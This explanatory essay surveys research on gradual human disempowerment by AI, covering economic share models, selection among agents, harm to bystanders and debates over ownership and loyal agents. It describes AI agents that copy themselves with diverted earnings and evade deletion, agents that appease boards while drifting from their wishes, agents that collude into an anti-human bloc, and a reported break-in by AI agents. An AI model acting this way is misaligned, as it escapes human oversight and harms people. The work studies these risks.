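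Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI systems did the work, that money would stop going mainly to workers. Companies would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power and don't have to pay it a minimum wage or provide social security. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so AI would take those jobs sooner.

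Companies may not replace workers all at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that humans will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If people in these teams let the assistant's values replace their own, and the teams still outcompete others because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from what people value even while people still do some of it.

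Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so customs that destroyed the communities practising them usually died out with those communities. AI systems can now write, spread and read cultural material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted its replies, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

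States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens tend to be less answerable to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less answerable too. An automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. States also compete, and according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), those that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

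Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on states to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, its citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

They also quote a 2024 post in which Critch gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. In comments on his 2021 post, he had given at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over AI until humans died out, and only about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These numbers are his personal judgments.

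Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and that people organise, resist and fight over new technology. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He expects the largest disruptions to come partly from people's anticipation of advanced AI, and calls such a disruption a social singularity.

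This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. But resistance also has to come early enough. In Critch's version with automated banks, people do resist, and their governments can no longer afford to win. Jedlička's mechanisms make the outcome less predictable, but they don't show that humans would keep control.

The research group AI Impacts knows of no case in which competition of this sort led to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to its 2024 wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*. The page adds that AI could make some races less destructive. For example, countries that knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were might have less reason to race.

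### Which agents spread

Kulveit and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, probably including future AIs. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as agents differ, new agents inherit the differences, and some kinds of agent spread faster than others. Hendrycks pointed out that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to earn more and companies will tend to copy it, even if no agent wants to spread.

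Suppose one agent in a thousand diverts some of its earnings to run more copies of itself, and these agents therefore spread 10% faster than other agents in each generation. They would make up half of all agents after about 73 generations, or six years if a generation lasts a month. If companies caught and deleted more than one in eleven of them per generation, they would die out. If companies caught only 8%, they would still reach half of all agents, but after about 580 generations.

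*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a similar result in a more general model. If AI variants spread faster by keeping more resources, the AI population stays aligned only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned variants. The penalty can come from monitors, developers who retire a model or customers who stop using it.

Rivalry helps here, since customers can leave only if there is another supplier. But a company has reason to penalise only the agents that harm it. Norden would delete an agent that stole from it, but might keep one that cheated suppliers or dumped waste in a river, especially if Calder's agent was doing the same. AI Impacts gives the example of companies using AI to find more effective pesticides whose harm is harder to trace. Competition between principals could thus remove disloyal agents and still favour loyal ones that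 harm everybody else.

People also select agents on purpose, as they have bred animals to be tame. Mohseni notes that in the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners, one partner controls the other. Mitochondria, for example, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, were once independent organisms, and most of their genes have since moved into the host's nucleus. For now, humans choose which models to copy and retrain, but they would have less control over selection if AI systems took over the training of their successors.

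### Harm to bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested whether an assistant that serves one person well can leave another person with less influence. They used small simulated worlds laid out as grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They measured a person's influence as

E = I(the person's next H actions ; the state of the world H steps later)

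where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the actions tells you about the result. If a bystander is equally likely to go left or right and the two choices lead to different rooms, E is 1 bit. If the assistant has placed a box so that both choices end in the same corridor, E is 0.

Yang and colleagues trained the assistant only to increase the user's influence, with no goal concerning the bystander. They then compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds. Similarly, an office assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for one manager would leave the manager's colleagues with worse ones.

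The simulated people followed fixed routines, so the bystander couldn't complain, adapt or get their own assistant. The rate also varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in identical worlds, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by changing what they train assistants to do, though a user choosing between two assistants has little reason to prefer the one that does less harm to strangers.

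Hugging Face was a bystander of this sort when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Critch describes a much worse possibility, a "flash war" between two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and to destroy the other country if the AI detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone, including people in uninvolved countries. In his second version, people make the final decision, but they act on the same false alarm, with the same result.

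### How the human share could shrink

Agents can also take land and electricity away from people by buying them. Suppose humans hold 90 units of all resources, which grow 5% a year, and firms run by AI hold 10 units, which grow 30% a year. After t years, the human share is

90 × 1.05^t / (90 × 1.05^t + 10 × 1.3^t)

| Year | Humans hold | AI-run firms hold | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
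| 10 | 147 | 138 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 239 | 1,900 | 11% |
| 30 | 389 | 26,200 | 1.5% |

After twenty years, humans are more than two and a half times richer, and nobody has taken anything from them. But some resources are limited. If everyone spends a tenth of their wealth on electricity and the supply stays the same, the price rises about 21-fold. Humans, who bought 90% of the electricity at first, can then afford only 11%. Even if the supply quadrupled, they would get about half as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they can no longer secure basic needs. In this example, relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment.

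The result depends on the gap between the growth rates. If the firms grew only 10% a year, humans would still hold 78% after twenty years. Growth of 30% a year for decades would be extraordinary, and shortages of land, minerals or electricity could slow the firms.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming particular growth rates. In its model, output requires physical capital, such as machines and computers, and thinking, which humans or AI can supply. Once AI can do every essential task, the share of income that pays for human thinking falls towards zero. If AI systems also control and invest their own earnings, a "dual" economy emerges, and humans' share of its capital falls towards zero even though the AI systems respect human property. Growiec and colleagues add that two economies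 on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting human property.

### Whether owning the firms would protect people

One objection is that humans may own the AI-run firms. If Norden's shareholders own everything its agents earn, their share doesn't shrink, however few decisions people make. In the example, humans would hold all 2,139 units after twenty years instead of 239.

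*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) offers a measure of how much income goes to AI:

S = (wages of AGI labour + returns on AGI-owned capital) / total income

If AGI labour earned 40 of every 100 units of income and AGI-owned capital earned 10, S would be 0.5. But if a human-owned company collected the 40 units, only 10 would go to AI systems. S therefore measures a loss of human income only where AI systems keep what they earn.

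Something has to fail before ownership stops mattering:

- Owners could lose control of their firms. A board that can't follow what its company does can't tell whether the company is withholding profits, and in Critch's story the boards are unsure whether their companies serve people or merely appease them.
- Firms without human owners could appear and outgrow the rest. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems might gain legal personhood, operate through human "puppets" or work illegally.
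- The law could stop protecting owners. Shares are claims that courts and police enforce, so they are worth little if the state no longer needs its citizens' support or can't make the firms obey.

Even if humans still owned every firm, that would protect few people. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for US stock ownership, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Most people live on their wages, so they could still be left with no income and little say.

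Kulveit and colleagues also cite a historical argument by Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, because new kinds of wealth grew faster than the property the aristocrats held. People who owned shares in the AI-run firms would be better placed than the aristocrats, as long as they owned the right firms and could keep buying into new ones.

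*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company for AI agents called an A-corp, argues that someone must receive the returns from automation. Governments could distribute them through tax credits or a universal basic income, and humans would still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital, which would give everyone an unsellable stake in capital income. Everyone's payments would rise as capital's share of income rose.

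Both answers rely on a state that still responds to its voters. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states respond partly because they need people's labour and taxes, governments would have to set up such a scheme before that need disappears. Growiec and colleagues assume in their policy analysis that AI systems don't take over.

### Whether loyal agents would prevent it

Readers of Critch's post replied that his story assumes misaligned agents after all. An agent loyal to its company's owners would compete just as hard but spend the proceeds on what the owners wanted. If farmland and oxygen were running out, it would warn the board and work as hard to secure them as to build factories. One reader added that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown. Loyal advisers would tell their leaders that the race would soon kill them too, and the leaders would have good reason to agree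 on limits, just as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the agent running a company at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the agent to act without them. The agent may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

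He also warned against treating numbers close to 1 as equal to 1. If each decision kept 99.99% of the agent's agreement with the board, 10,000 decisions without a correction would leave 37% of it. This calculation assumes that the small errors all push in the same direction and that the agent doesn't correct them itself. An agent that wanted to do what the board wanted would have reason to look for such errors.

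His critics replied that an agent that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about the word, but it affects which remedy would work. Better training could fix misalignment, but if the problem is competition between boards, a better-trained agent would still follow an order to stop checking in.

How much an agent's loyalty would cost its company also matters. Suppose one of the firms growing 30% a year pays its owners 1% of its holdings annually, and so grows 29%. After twenty years, it is about 14% smaller than a rival that paid out nothing. This disadvantage would rarely drive a firm out of business. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he feared that firms that ignored human values would win early, before the others could agree on anything.

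Mohseni's model shows how much depends on alignment. Suppose AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands. Humans are then as well off as before AI if they get a share 1/s of all resources, or 20% if s is 5. An AI that cares nothing for humans lets them have 20% only if it needs them or fears them:

- If the AI needs human labour and institutions, and 20% is enough to sustain them, both sides can gain as long as the AI could produce less than 80% of its full output without humans.
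- If the AI doesn't need humans at all, they keep 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of its output in a conflict.

Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, and the damage humans can do shrinks as a share of its output. Eventually only its concern for humans would protect them. If the AI always wants more resources, the concern needed to protect humans approaches perfect alignment. This supports both Critch's readers, who thought alignment was decisive, and Critch, who thought nearly aligned systems might not be good enough. Most of Mohseni's results treat all AI systems as a single party, so they leave out much of the competition that Critch describes.

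Loyal agents would also protect only the people they were loyal to. Someone who owns no shares and can't afford an agent would have no agent loyal to them. If every company's agents served its owners perfectly, the owners could agree to save the farmland they depended on and still outbid everyone else for the food.

### What limits on competition would cost

Rivalry between companies makes an anti-human bloc harder to form, because it discourages Norden and Calder from sharing one agent and gives each a reason to expose the other's agent. But it also gives each company a reason to cut human review before the other does.

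Rivalry between AI systems could protect people directly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence too powerful for humans to punish would not necessarily cause a catastrophe if it had to compete with rivals for what humans produce. If people could take their work to a rival, the superintelligence would have reason to leave them something. As in Mohseni's model, that reason would last only while the AIs depended on what humans supply. Competition between companies erodes that dependence by pushing each of them to replace people with machines.

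Critch recommended reducing the pressure to compete to a more tolerable level. Kulveit and colleagues list rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue to support people. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

In the example of the 90 and 10 units, suppose the government transfers just enough of the firms' growth to humans every year to keep the human share from falling below a chosen level. The firms still grow 30% on what they keep, but the transferred units grow only 5%, so total growth is slower than it would be without the transfers.

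| Rule | Share of the firms' growth transferred | Total after 20 years | Humans hold after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | None | 2,139 | 239 |
| Keep the human share at 50% once it has fallen that far | About 42% | 1,422 | 711 |
| Keep the human share at 90% from the start | 75% | 425 | 382 |

Humans end up with the most under the middle rule, because the firms have time to grow before the transfers begin. But by then humans have less control than they would under the strict rule, and the firms, which hold half of everything, might be able to block the transfers.

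The total size of the economy matters because countries compete too. A country's economy would be 1.5 times as large if it never taxed its firms as it would be if it kept the human share at 50%, and five times as large as if it kept the share at 90%. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least say. Limits would therefore have to bind rival countries at the same time. Similarly, Critch's boards would all have to keep their meetings, but competition law may forbid them from agreeing to do so.

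Each country would also want proof that the other was complying. AI agents could help check, because they could read far more records than human inspectors. But if agents working for rival governments learned to verify each other's promises, they would also have removed one of the main obstacles to forming a bloc.
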